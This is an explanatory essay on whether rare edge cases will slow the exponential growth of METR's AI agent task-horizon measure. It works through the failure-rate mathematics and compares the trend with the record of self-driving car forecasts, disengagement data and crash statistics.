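# Do long tails of rare situations break forecasts from AI task-horizon trends?

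## What the task-horizon trend measures and what the long-tail objection claims

A time horizon, or task horizon, measures how long a task an AI agent can complete. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line, to carry out a task in many steps without a person directing each one. A task's length is the time a skilled human needs to do it, and an agent's horizon is the length at which it succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025. The longest measured horizon has grown exponentially since 2019, and forecasters extend this trend to estimate when AI agents could take over projects that occupy people for months or years.

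A common objection is that the trend will slow because long projects involve many unusual situations, which AI systems learn to handle slowly. On this view, the remaining progress will take far longer than the trend suggests, as it did with self-driving cars.

### How METR measures a horizon

For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), METR assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, and rated each by how long it takes a person, from one second to 30 hours. The tasks include picking the shell script out of four file names, which takes three seconds, and writing custom graphics-processor code to make a trading simulator run thirty times faster, which takes eight hours. Professionals with about five years of experience on average attempted most of the tasks, and a task's time rating is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. The researchers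 estimated the times themselves for 21 tasks that had no successful attempts.

The agents then try the same tasks, about eight times each. METR reduces every run to a success or a failure; where a task yields a graded score, the cutoff is roughly human performance. Success rates fall as tasks get longer, and the researchers summarize the decline for each agent with a logistic curve, an S-shaped function of the logarithm of human time. One way to write it is

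p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. When t equals h, p is one half whatever the value of β.

Suppose an agent produced these (invented) results:

| Human time for the task | Successes in 90 runs | Success rate | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 80 | 89% | 8 to 1 |
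| 1 hour | 60 | 67% | 2 to 1 |
| 4 hours | 30 | 33% | 1 to 2 |
| 16 hours | 10 | 11% | 1 to 8 |

Each fourfold increase in length divides the odds by four, as the formula predicts when β is 1. The odds then equal h/t, and they are 2 to 1 on a one-hour task, so h, the 50% horizon, is two hours. Success at 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is 30 minutes. The agent attempted no two-hour or 30-minute tasks, so both horizons are estimates from the fitted curve. A steeper curve would bring them closer together. If β were 2 and h were still two hours, the 80% horizon would be one hour.

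On its running results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns against several misreadings. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works for two hours. It also does not mean that the agent has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, but among tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times also come from people new to the project. When Kwa and colleagues compared groups on issues in METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers, so a horizon of several hours may correspond to much less time for someone who knows the project.

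The choice of 50% is partly practical. Measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Kwa and colleagues also computed 80% horizons, which were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons but doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days compared with 207.

### The trend and its extrapolation

GPT-2, from 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had a 50% horizon of 110 minutes. The horizons of leading models between them lay close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 207 days (about seven months), with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Models from 2024 onward already seemed to be above that line. METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks in January and estimated a doubling time of 131 days since 2023.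 *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information's coverage of METR's latest update, gives a horizon of about one work week and a doubling time of 3.6 months for November 2026.

A forecaster extrapolates the trend by multiplying the doubling time by the number of doublings between a starting horizon and a target horizon, which is log₂(target/start). A work week is 40 hours and a work year is about 2,000 hours, at the 167 hours a month that Kwa and colleagues use, so going from a one-week horizon to a one-year horizon is a 50-fold increase, or 5.64 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that takes about 20 months, so a one-week horizon in November 2026 would become a one-year horizon in mid-2028. At seven months per doubling, it takes 39.5 months and would end in early 2030.

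Real forecasts follow the same pattern with some judgment added. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, started from a best horizon of about five hours. The 2019–2025 pace implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra raised this to 24 in case the faster recent pace was the better guide. By early March, METR had already estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for a new model, though the confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

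AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* describes the more elaborate version behind the group's "AI 2027" scenario. The group asked experts for a range of doubling times and for the horizon at which an agent could match human programmers. One expert's 80% interval for that horizon ran from 16 to 4,000 hours. The calculation also allowed for faster growth if agents acquire general planning skills or start to speed up AI research, and for slower growth if the easy gains run out. Because the forecasters already allowed for a slowdown, someone who presses the long-tail objection has to argue that they gave it too little weight.

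The slope of the trend line is better established than any single model's horizon. In a March note on its modeling assumptions, METR (2026) found that fitting other reasonable curves would lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizons by up to 100%. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole analysis. The horizons were sensitive to it, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

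Equal multiples of human time may not be equal steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) estimates how hard each of METR's tasks is for AI from the results of 26 systems. Difficulty hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks but rises steadily elsewhere, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. An agent improving at a constant pace would therefore seem to speed up as its horizon crossed the two-to-30-minute range and slow down afterward, so some bends in the plotted line could come from using human time to measure difficulty.

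### From horizons to failure rates

The long-tail objection is about failures, and a horizon can be restated in terms of failure rates. A failure here is an error that ends the task, so a mistake that the agent notices and repairs does not count. The failure rate, or hazard, is the chance of failing in the next unit of human task time, given no failure so far. For a car, the unit would be a mile. The mean time between failures is the average task time from one failure to the next.

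Suppose the failure rate is constant at λ per hour. Cut a task of t hours into n short steps. The agent gets through one step with probability 1 − λt/n, and through all of them with probability (1 − λt/n)^n. As the steps become shorter and more numerous, this approaches

S(t) = e^(−λt)

where S(t) is the chance of reaching hour t without a failure. The mean time between failures is the area under that curve, which is 1/λ. The 50% horizon h is the length at which S(t) has dropped to one half:

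e^(−λh) = 1/2, so h = (ln 2)/λ ≈ 0.69 × mean time between failures.

The horizon is shorter than the mean time between failures because a few very long runs without failure pull the mean up. A horizon of one work week, 40 hours, corresponds to a mean of 58 hours between failures, or a failure rate of about 1.7% per hour. A horizon of one work year corresponds to a mean of 2,885 hours and a rate of about 0.035% per hour. Doubling the horizon means halving the failure rate, so a forecaster who extends the line from a week to a year assumes that developers will eliminate 98% of the fatal errors that agents still make per hour of task.

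A constant failure rate is a simplification. It would make the 50% horizon about 3.1 times as long as the 80% horizon, but Kwa and colleagues measured a ratio of four to six.

### Rare, hard and costly situations

In a long-tailed (or heavy-tailed) distribution, many kinds of situation are each rare but together make up a substantial share of all cases. One of these rare situations is called an edge case. Examples include a traffic light that has lost power and a software library that misbehaves only on one old version of an operating system.

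A long tail is hard to learn because each kind of edge case is rare, even when edge cases as a whole are common. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds, each of which turns up once in 100,000 hours of work. A person who works 2,000 hours a year would meet any particular kind about once in 50 years. Yet an edge case of some kind would turn up every ten hours on average, or about four times in a week-long task. If an agent failed on all of them, teaching it to handle one kind would remove only a ten-thousandth of those failures.

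People also use "long tail" loosely for situations that are hard or where mistakes do serious damage, but such situations aren't necessarily rare. Deciding how to divide a large program into parts is hard, and programmers do it all the time. Overwriting the only copy of a customer database does severe damage and takes one ordinary command. Rare situations can also be easy. A programmer can usually read a configuration file in an obscure format they have never seen before.

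The remedy depends on whether the objection is that situations are rare, that they are hard, or that mistakes in them are serious. More examples or better generalization from few examples would help with rare situations. Hard situations require more ability, however many examples there are. Where mistakes are serious, users demand higher reliability, perhaps 99% instead of 50%, and the same agent can reach that level only on much shorter tasks. METR's scoring doesn't account for how serious a mistake is, so a run that fails on a small formatting error and a run that wipes the disk would each count as one failure. The curve doesn't account for rarity either, since it measures tasks only by how long they take humans.

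### The objection, premise by premise

Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. Long tasks contain more rare situations than short ones.
2. Agents tend to fail in situations of a kind they have rarely seen.
3. One such failure is enough to sink the whole task.
4. Agents learn the remaining rare situations ever more slowly, because each kind turns up less often than the kinds they have already learned.
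5. Therefore the horizon trend will bend.

If rare situations occur at a steady rate per hour, longer tasks contain more of them. METR's definition of a task strengthens the point. Its typical long task resembles debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only in light of what the solver has already tried. A thousand one-hour math problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could split them up. Work like debugging can lead an agent into circumstances that no short task contains.

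It is less clear that agents must fail in situations they have rarely seen. People finish long projects full of surprises, which the AI Futures Project attributes to memory, planning and the ability to learn new skills along the way. Agents with the same general abilities could handle many unfamiliar situations, and on this account later doublings of the task horizon might come more easily than early ones. This is a conjecture about how skills combine, but it does show that rarity in the training data is distinct from failure and that the link between them has to be measured.

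Whether one mistake makes an agent fail the whole task depends on how well the agent recovers. Kwa and colleagues examined 31 failed runs by a GPT-4 model and 32 by o1, a later OpenAI model. The GPT-4 model failed 12 times because it repeated an action that had already failed, while o1 did so only twice. Failures from giving up too early rose from 8 to 16, although o1 was failing on harder tasks. The samples are small and both models are now old. Still, the share of mistakes that cause the whole task to fail can evidently fall, and when it does, the horizon grows even if the agent runs into as many surprises as before.

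The long-tail objection depends mostly on the speed of learning. Between 2019 and 2025, long tasks already contained surprises and agents already failed on them, yet the horizon doubled every seven months. These failures explain why success falls with task length, but not why the doubling time would change. For the doubling time to lengthen, the cost of each further halving of the failure rate has to grow faster than developers' spending on it.

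Rare situations could plausibly make training more expensive. In a 2020 report that the AI Futures Project quotes, Cotra argued that the cost of training depends on how much data it takes to tell whether a change to a model has improved it. It takes more data when there are "categories of inputs which are very rare but very important to performance". If a situation appears once in a million examples, a developer needs millions of examples to see whether the model now handles it better.

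But developers' inputs have been growing too. Suppose that each halving of the failure rate requires four times as much total experience, and that developers quadruple the total every seven months. Learning per example then slows, as the objection claims, but the horizon still doubles every seven months. The horizon's growth would slow only if each halving came to require more than four times as much total experience, or if experience grew more slowly.

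### What it would mean for the trend to break

The strongest version of the conclusion is a stall, in which horizon growth falls below exponential and levels off, and a one-year horizon may never arrive. A weaker version is a slower trend, in which growth stays exponential but the doubling time lengthens. If the doubling time went from 3.6 months to 14, the step from a week to a year would take 79 months. The date for a one-year horizon would move from 2028 to 2033, even though the points would again settle on a straight line with a lower slope.

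The measured trend could also continue while real work lags behind. The benchmark gap is the difference between an agent's horizon on test tasks and its horizon on the work people delegate to it. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates this gap using figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their internal use of AI. At 80% success, the benchmark horizons that Naam infers from a general index of model capability are 33 times as long as the horizon on OpenAI's own work and 41 times as long as the one on Google's. A constant 33-fold gap equals about five doublings, so at 3.6 months per doubling it would delay every milestone in real work by 18 months without changing the slope of the trend. Naam argues that the gap is widening, which would mean that the horizon on real work takes longer to double than the benchmark horizon.

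In that situation, every premise of the long-tail argument could be true without METR's plot bending. METR designs its tasks to be self-contained and well specified so that they are fair to both people and agents, which may remove many of the odd circumstances of ordinary work. But a stall or slowdown in the benchmark horizon should appear in METR's results if the suite contains tasks long enough to reveal it. In May 2026, METR marked all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with the tasks it then had. The November update added tasks that take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

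## What was forecast for self-driving cars and what happened

Self-driving cars are the usual precedent for the long-tail objection. By the early 2010s, cars could drive themselves well in demonstrations, and companies promised products within a few years. Most of those products arrived late or never. People who doubt the horizon trend expect similar delays and failures with AI agents.

### Forecasts and outcomes

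Optimism about self-driving cars was less common than people now remember, and the famous optimistic forecasts came mostly from executives. In *Self-driving car bets* (2023), the AI researcher Paul Christiano recalls asking people in tech and academia in 2016 about the odds of self-driving taxis in ten US cities by 2023. Almost all of them thought 50% was too high, and the three who worked on self-driving cars said it seemed crazy.

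Among the skeptics, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded iRobot, published dated predictions on January 1, 2018, and has scored them every January since. The source for Elon Musk's most recent forecast in the table is Liu Xi (2026), in China's *National Business Daily*.

| Date | Who | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, economists | It is hard to imagine rules that would let software turn left across oncoming traffic | Wrong. Google was testing cars on city streets by 2010 |
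| Sept. 2012 | Sergey Brin, Google co-founder | One could "count on one hand" the years until ordinary people could use self-driving cars | Late. Selected Phoenix residents rode with a safety driver from 2017, and the public rode without one from October 2020 |
| Aug. 2013 | Nissan | Several self-driving models on sale by 2020 | Missed. Its 2020 models needed an attentive driver |
| Dec. 2015 | Musk | Complete autonomy in about two years | Missed |
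| Early 2016 | Christiano | Better than even odds of self-driving taxis in ten US cities by July 2023 | About three years late |
| July 2016 | BMW, Intel and Mobileye | Fully automated cars in series production by 2021 | Missed |
| Aug. 2016 | Ford | A high-volume robotaxi with no steering wheel in service in 2021 | Missed. Ford's partner Argo AI closed in 2022 |
| Oct. 2016 | Musk | A Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Missed |
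| Jan. 2018 | Brooks | Limited driverless taxi services in ten major US cities no earlier than 2025 | Correct. Waymo passed ten cities in 2026 |
| Jan. 2018 | Brooks | A driverless taxi that picks up and drops off anywhere within some area of a major US city no earlier than 2032 | Probably wrong. Anyone in San Francisco could hail a Waymo from June 2024, though it may stop a short walk away |
| Apr. 2019 | Musk | Over a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Missed. There were none |
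| 2020–2023 | Musk, yearly | Full self-driving by the end of the year, in varying words | Missed each time |
| 2025 | Musk | 500 robotaxis by the end of the year | Missed. Texas had 42 on its register in June 2026 |

Brooks's forecasts can fail only if the technology arrives early, and Musk's only if it arrives late. "No earlier than 2025" is correct if the service arrives in 2026, in 2060 or never, so a cautious forecaster can collect many correct answers. Brooks did better than that on the ten cities, where his date was only about a year off. The skeptics' errors were also less visible than Musk's, because predictions that something won't happen aren't announced at press conferences. For example, a commenter on Christiano's essay predicted in July 2023 that self-driving taxis would find no passengers, but Waymo provided 15 million rides in 2025.

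### Where deployment stands in late 2026

Waymo, which began as a Google project, runs the largest self-driving car service in the United States. It operates in 15 US cities (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Two recalls in November each covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the entire fleet (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Most of the cars are in a few places. Bloomberg estimated that more than 1,200 were in San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles, but only dozens in cities such as Denver and San Antonio (reproduced in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*).

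In February, Waymo was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six metropolitan areas, according to *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). California alone has since come close to that figure. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) cites data from the state's regulator showing 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, or about 357,000 a week, up 50% from a year earlier.

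These cars have no human driver on board, but people still help them remotely. Waymo's remote staff assisted stopped cars in California 161,824 times in the third quarter, about four times per 100 rides. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving AI from 2017 to 2022, has argued that the companies have partly moved the human driver out of passengers' sight.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on November 11, after its cars repeatedly drove into active construction zones. The company then paused freeway driving nationwide. It had offered freeway trips in five of the 13 operating areas it counts, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

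Tesla is far behind Waymo. It began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025 with a safety monitor in each car, and first offered the public rides without one in January 2026. By June the service covered the whole Austin area, but only about 20 cars were running unsupervised, and Texas had registered 42 Tesla robotaxis compared with 577 of Waymo's, as Liu reports. In August the Austin fleet appeared to have stopped using monitors, according to Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*. Tesla's unsupervised driving is growing quickly from a small base. It totaled nearly two million miles by the end of September, as Su Yang (2026), for Tencent News, reports from the company's results, while Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter alone. Driver assistance has been much easier to sell than autonomy, and Tesla has 1.74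 million subscribers to a version that a driver must supervise.

### Christiano's bets

Christiano's forecast is the most useful in the table because it came with a probability, a deadline and a test that other people had agreed to. In early 2016, Christiano bet at even odds that self-driving ride-hailing would be available in ten US cities by July 2023, then made a dozen similar bets because so many people disagreed. Some of these required the service to cover more than half of a city's commutes. Christiano put the chance of ten cities at 60% in April 2016, 50–60% in mid-2017 and below 50% by 2018.

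Christiano conceded in July 2023, when only Waymo's service in Phoenix clearly qualified. Commenters pointed out that Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, was running or preparing services in seven or eight cities, but riders often had to join a waiting list, and in San Francisco many could travel only at night.

Looking back, Christiano thought 30–40% would have been a better estimate in 2016, but that 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%. By 2023, the technology and permits were far enough along that small changes in events could have moved the date of the tenth city a lot.

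A reader asked whether Christiano would take the same bet for July 2028, and Christiano said yes. Christiano's median estimate was that members of the public could hail a self-driving car in ten of the 50 largest US cities in another 2.5 years, or by about January 2026. Waymo was in six metropolitan areas that February and in 14 cities by September 2 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Twelve of those cities are among the 50 largest. Waymo admitted riders gradually in some of them, and San Antonio and San Diego opened to everyone only on October 14 (Waymo, 2026, *From the road*). The revised forecast was therefore off by less than a year, even if "the public" means everyone.

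### What the forecasts rested on

Nobody in the table arrived at a date by measuring a failure rate and extending it. Brin made his forecast a few weeks after Google announced that its cars had driven 300,000 miles under computer control without an accident. That record rules out, at 95% confidence, only accident rates above one per 100,000 miles. (If accidents happen at a rate of r per mile, the chance of n miles without one is e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn reaches 3.) It was too short to show that the cars were as safe as American drivers, who have a police-reported crash about once every 500,000 miles. Google's cars also had safety drivers, who presumably prevented some accidents.

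Individual demonstrations were even less informative. Karpathy told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that a flawless ride through Palo Alto in an early Waymo car, around 2014, had made the technology seem very close.

The carmakers were announcing plans. When Ford said it intended to sell a vehicle in five years, it told investors where it would spend money but gave no estimate of how often the vehicle would fail. Musk based his figure of a million robotaxis on how many cars Tesla would have built with the necessary cameras and computers. Tesla could count those cars, but it had no comparable basis for assuming that a software update would let them drive unsupervised by 2020. Christiano relied on a general principle that seven years is a long time and that people are too confident in extrapolating from current limitations. He made his forecast after 10–20 hours of reading about the field.

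California began publishing companies' reports of disengagements, the moments when a human takes over from the system, in early 2016, so anyone forecasting after that had a measured trend to extend. If forecasters had extended such a trend and it had then stopped holding, this would be a close precedent for a break in the task-horizon trend. Failed promises and product plans are a much weaker precedent.

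The self-driving record is relevant to the parts of a horizon forecast that nobody has measured. A forecaster can extend METR's trend line to a one-year horizon, but still has to judge whether an agent with that horizon could take over a year-long project. The experts AI Futures Project consulted differed enormously on the horizon needed to match human programmers. People got this sort of judgment wrong about self-driving cars. Christiano concluded that the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" is much larger than it looks from outside, and expected the same throughout machine learning.

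The better driving forecasts took about 1.4 to 1.6 times as long to come true as predicted. Brin forecast five years, but it took eight before the public could ride without a safety driver in Phoenix, a factor of 1.6. Christiano forecast seven and a half years, but it took roughly ten and a half, a factor of 1.4. If the 20 months forecast for reaching a one-year horizon stretched in the same proportion, they would become 28 to 32 months, and the date would move from mid-2028 to the spring or summer of 2029. This comparison is lenient because it leaves out forecasts like Ford's that never came true. But saying that self-driving was late could mean a delay of 40% or one of decades.

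### Problems that reveal their size as people solve them

Steve Newman, a co-creator of Google Docs, offers a deeper explanation for the delays that would also apply to forecasts of AI agents. In *The AI Progress Paradox* (2023), on the blog Second Thoughts, he argues that developers discover some problems only after solving others. They can't put a car on the road and learn about windblown trash until it can stay in its lane, and the car won't cover enough miles to meet many emergency crews until it can deal with trash. Their estimate of the total work therefore grows as they make progress.

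People knew that driving involved many odd situations, but some were hard to imagine in advance. Newman knew of no one who had predicted that people would disable self-driving cars by putting traffic cones on their hoods. One Cruise car drove into a construction area and stopped in wet concrete. Newman concludes that estimates based on what a system can do now will always tend to be optimistic, and that the finish line for human-level AI moves away almost as fast as the field approaches it.

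The best reply to Newman's argument is that it concerns how much progress remains, while a trend measures how fast progress is. The measured doubling time already includes the time developers spent on unforeseen difficulties, so the slope would not change if new ones arose at the same rate and took as much work to solve.

A receding finish line would still delay the date, and the size of the delay depends on how fast it recedes. Suppose that automating some kind of project seems to require a one-year horizon, but the estimate of what it requires doubles every year as developers discover new difficulties. An agent's horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows by 1/3.6 doublings a month, and the requirement grows by 1/12. The gap of 5.64 doublings between a week and a year then closes in

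5.64 / (1/3.6 − 1/12) ≈ 29 months

instead of 20. By then the requirement would be a horizon of more than five years, and the agent would have met it. For the finish line to recede as fast as agents approach it, the requirement would also have to double every 3.6 months.

When Newman applied this reasoning to language models in 2023, the models were good at tasks that a person could plausibly do in a few minutes, in one pass and without knowing the context. Newman doubted that scaling them up would let them do long, iterative work. Progress since then has partly overtaken that view, as agents now complete some software tasks that take a person a week. Newman had allowed for such surprises, because particular tasks often turn out not to need general intelligence, as happened with chess.

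The argument is stronger for work outside METR's self-contained tasks. The next layer of difficulties may appear only when someone gives an agent a real project, with undocumented systems and colleagues who change their minds. Newman's mechanism would then produce a gap between agents' benchmark scores and their performance on real projects.

### Causes other than edge cases

Some of the delay was unrelated to rare situations on the road, most clearly the part caused by regulation, and that delay is a poor guide to how fast agents will learn. Waymo planned to begin commercial service in London in September 2026 but still had no permit by the middle of that month, according to *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas* (Popa, 2026). California approved Waymo's expansion into San Diego in mid-August, and rides began about two weeks later, so the permit probably determined the date.

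But permits don't explain why so few companies had anything to deploy. Texas passed a law allowing cars without drivers in 2017, and Arizona's governor issued an order permitting them in 2018. Companies could have launched there years before California was ready, but by 2020 only Waymo's service around Phoenix had opened to the general public. Some of the preparation for a new city also isn't regulatory. According to Waymo's *Servus München* (2026), the company plans to map Munich's streets and test with specialists behind the wheel before opening to the public toward the end of 2027, more than a year after the announcement.

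Cost also mattered, because a company that loses money on its service has reason to expand slowly even if the driving is good enough. Waymo's cars carry expensive sensors, and the service needs depots, chargers, cleaning and remote staff. Hong reports that Alphabet's Other Bets division, which includes Waymo and several smaller businesses, lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026.

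At Tesla, at least, the bottleneck was how well the cars drove. The company uses cameras instead of costly laser sensors and has factory capacity for more than 125,000 Cybercabs (its purpose-built robotaxis) a year, so it should have been the first to deploy at scale if hardware were the main obstacle. In June 2026 it had about 20 unsupervised cars, and Musk said the company was waiting for a better version of its software before adding many more.

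Some investors and parent companies also gave up. Uber sold its self-driving unit, Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI in 2022, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024. These withdrawals are hard to count as a separate cause, because slow technical progress was one of the reasons for them. Waymo, which had a working service, raised $16 billion in February 2026.

Cruise's collapse had several causes, including an edge case that its car handled badly. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi also hit the pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged the person about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Three weeks later California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing the danger to the public and the company's misrepresentation of its safety record. Cruise then took its driverless cars off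 the road nationwide. A more candid company might have survived the same accident, and with a second large operator, robotaxi service might have reached its tenth city a year or two earlier.

The quality of the driving seems to explain most of the delay up to about 2020, since companies with permission and money still couldn't remove the safety driver. Permits, costs and the loss of Cruise explain more of the delay since then. AI agents will face some similar obstacles, such as liability rules and companies' reluctance to hand over important work. These would slow the use of agents but wouldn't affect the horizon that METR measures.

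### Arguing from one technology

Even a complete explanation of the delay would cover only one technology, and people cite self-driving cars because they were late. Suppose ten prominent applications of AI each had an independent 20% chance of arriving several years behind schedule. The chance of at least one such delay would be 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. A skeptic could therefore usually find a late example, even if most applications were not late.

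Some forecasts have erred in the other direction, by underestimating AI. Newman acknowledges that people have repeatedly and confidently predicted that AI would not manage some task for years, and that AI then did it almost at once. Christiano reported about as many errors in each direction over seven years of predictions about AI, and considered it a mistake to infer from driving alone that reliability will hold back applications in general.

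Driving is still a better comparison for AI agents than a randomly chosen technology that arrived later than forecast. It was among the first attempts to put machine learning in charge of a long, open-ended activity in the physical world, and developers had billions of dollars and many years to work on the rare situations. But a driver has to react within seconds and often can't undo a mistake, whereas an agent writing software can usually run a test and try again. To use the driving record as evidence against the horizon trend, someone would have to show that the delay was caused by the long tail of rare situations, which driving and software share, and not by the greater difficulty of recovering from mistakes on the road.

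## How failure rates in self-driving fell, and which edge cases remained

If the long tail had stalled self-driving, failure rates would have stopped falling once developers had handled the common situations. No public series measures those rates under constant conditions. But Tesla owners log when they take over, California collects disengagement reports from companies that test on its roads, and a federal order requires operators to report crashes. These records cover different kinds of failure and show different rates of improvement.

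### METR's estimate for Tesla

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* measured driving in the same units as the horizon trend by counting an hour without a disengagement as success on an hour-long task. The data covered Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which owners have to supervise, and came from the FSD Community Tracker, a website that combines surveys with records from two apps.

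METR dropped software versions with few city or highway miles and gave the two kinds of road equal weight. It converted distance to time by assuming 30 miles per hour in cities and 60 on highways. It then multiplied the mean time between disengagements by ln 2, which gives the 50% horizon if the failure rate is constant. If a version averages 100 miles between disengagements, the 50 city miles take 100 minutes and the 50 highway miles take 50, so the mean time is 150 minutes and the 50% horizon is 104 minutes.

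Tesla's self-driving horizon doubled about every 20 months, much more slowly than horizons in software, mathematics and science questions, which were doubling every two to six months. Still, METR found no clear sign that growth was slower than exponential in driving or any other field it examined. If agents' horizons slowed to Tesla's pace, they would take 113 months to grow from one week to one year, reaching one year in spring 2036 instead of mid-2028.

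METR noted that Tesla owners may switch the system on only where they expect it to work, which would make the measured horizon too long. If they use newer versions in harder conditions, the measured growth would also be too slow. METR thought it a bigger problem that the series follows Tesla when Waymo was probably far ahead, because the agent trend follows the best model at each date. Waymo had claimed thousands of miles between interventions since 2017, but it didn't publish the data METR needed.

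Later tracker data are erratic. Electrek reported 489 miles between necessary disengagements for version 13, up from an average of 183 for the 12.5 releases. Tesla had promised a five- to sixfold improvement, and this was 2.7-fold. Electrek later put version 13 at about 400 miles. According to Gordon Johnson, a financial analyst whom PWS cites, city miles between critical disengagements peaked at 4,109 with version 14.1 in October 2025 and fell to 809 with version 14.2. Roth, in *The Tracker Shows a Collapse*, finds the measure still near its version 13 level in May 2026.

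These numbers fit very different growth rates. The distance between critical disengagements was about 400 miles on version 13. It then doubled every three months if the series ends at the October peak, doubled in about a year if it ends at version 14.2, and barely grew on Roth's reading. The comparison is rough because the later figures cover only city driving. The tenfold gain at the peak mostly vanished with the next release, so it probably reflects who was driving and where. The FSD Community Tracker also ranks versions with little more than 1,000 reported miles, a quarter of the distance between critical disengagements at the peak. A 20-month doubling time would have taken 400 miles to about 600 over a year. That lies between the later readings, so the new data don't contradict METR's estimate or do much to confirm it.

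Electrek reports that Tesla's head of self-driving has named 700,000 miles between critical interventions as the target for unsupervised driving. Reaching that from 489 miles would take 10.5 doublings, or more than 17 years at METR's pace. Yet Tesla already runs a few cars without supervision in Texas. A company can start unsupervised driving much earlier if it chooses the streets, and owners' experience across the whole country is a poor guide to how its cars perform on those streets.

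### Disengagements in California

California's reports go back further and cover Waymo. The table gives miles per disengagement from the companies' annual filings, rounded to two figures.

| Reporting year | Waymo | Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1,200 | – |
| 2016 | 5,100 | 54 |
| 2017 | 5,600 | 1,300 |
| 2018 | 11,000 | 5,200 |
| 2019 | 13,000 | 12,000 |
| 2020 | 30,000 | 29,000 |
| 2021 | 8,000 | 42,000 |
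| 2022 | 17,000 | 96,000 |
| 2023 | 17,000 | – |

The distance Waymo's cars drove per disengagement doubled about every 13 months from 2015 to 2020, then fell by almost three quarters in a year. The doubling time from 2015 to 2023 was 25 months. Someone who saw only the figures from 2020 onward might conclude that progress had stalled. Cruise's distance per disengagement doubled about every ten months from 2017 to 2022.

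The fall in Waymo's miles per disengagement in 2021 is probably weak evidence about its software. Waymo drove nearly four times as many test miles in California that year as in 2020, and many more of them in San Francisco, where the streets are harder than in the suburbs around its headquarters. A company that moves its test cars to a harder place as soon as they master an easier one can improve for years without its disengagement rate falling. A company can also lower its disengagement rate without improving its software, by repeating familiar routes.

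Companies also count disengagements differently. The state asks them to report those caused by a failure of the technology or needed for safety, but each company judges which takeovers qualify. A cautious safety driver also takes over more often than a relaxed one. The series excludes driverless miles in commercial service, so it leaves out the best-tested driving while still including experimental driving.

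Comparing companies by distance per disengagement can be misleading. Cruise reported more than five times Waymo's distance per disengagement in 2022, but lost its driverless permits the next year. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) found that Cruise's driverless cars had a higher crash rate per mile in San Francisco than Waymo's. The disengagement data do show that both companies improved greatly before 2021, but they can't supply a doubling time that should be applied to AI agents.

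### Crashes compared with human drivers

Crashes are harder to exclude by narrowing a definition. The most recent independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, started from 977 incidents that operators had reported to the federal government between July 2021 and December 2024. Companies had to report very minor contact, while people often don't report even real crashes, so the researchers read each account and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They removed some incidents, such as those in parking lots or under manual control, and the answer was yes or maybe for only 22% of the remaining 736.

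Only Waymo publishes the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. Its driverless cars had 64 police-reported crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same urban areas and years had 4.06 per million, excluding freeways. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%), and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. Its overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin the rates were about equal, but Waymo had only two police-reported crashes there.

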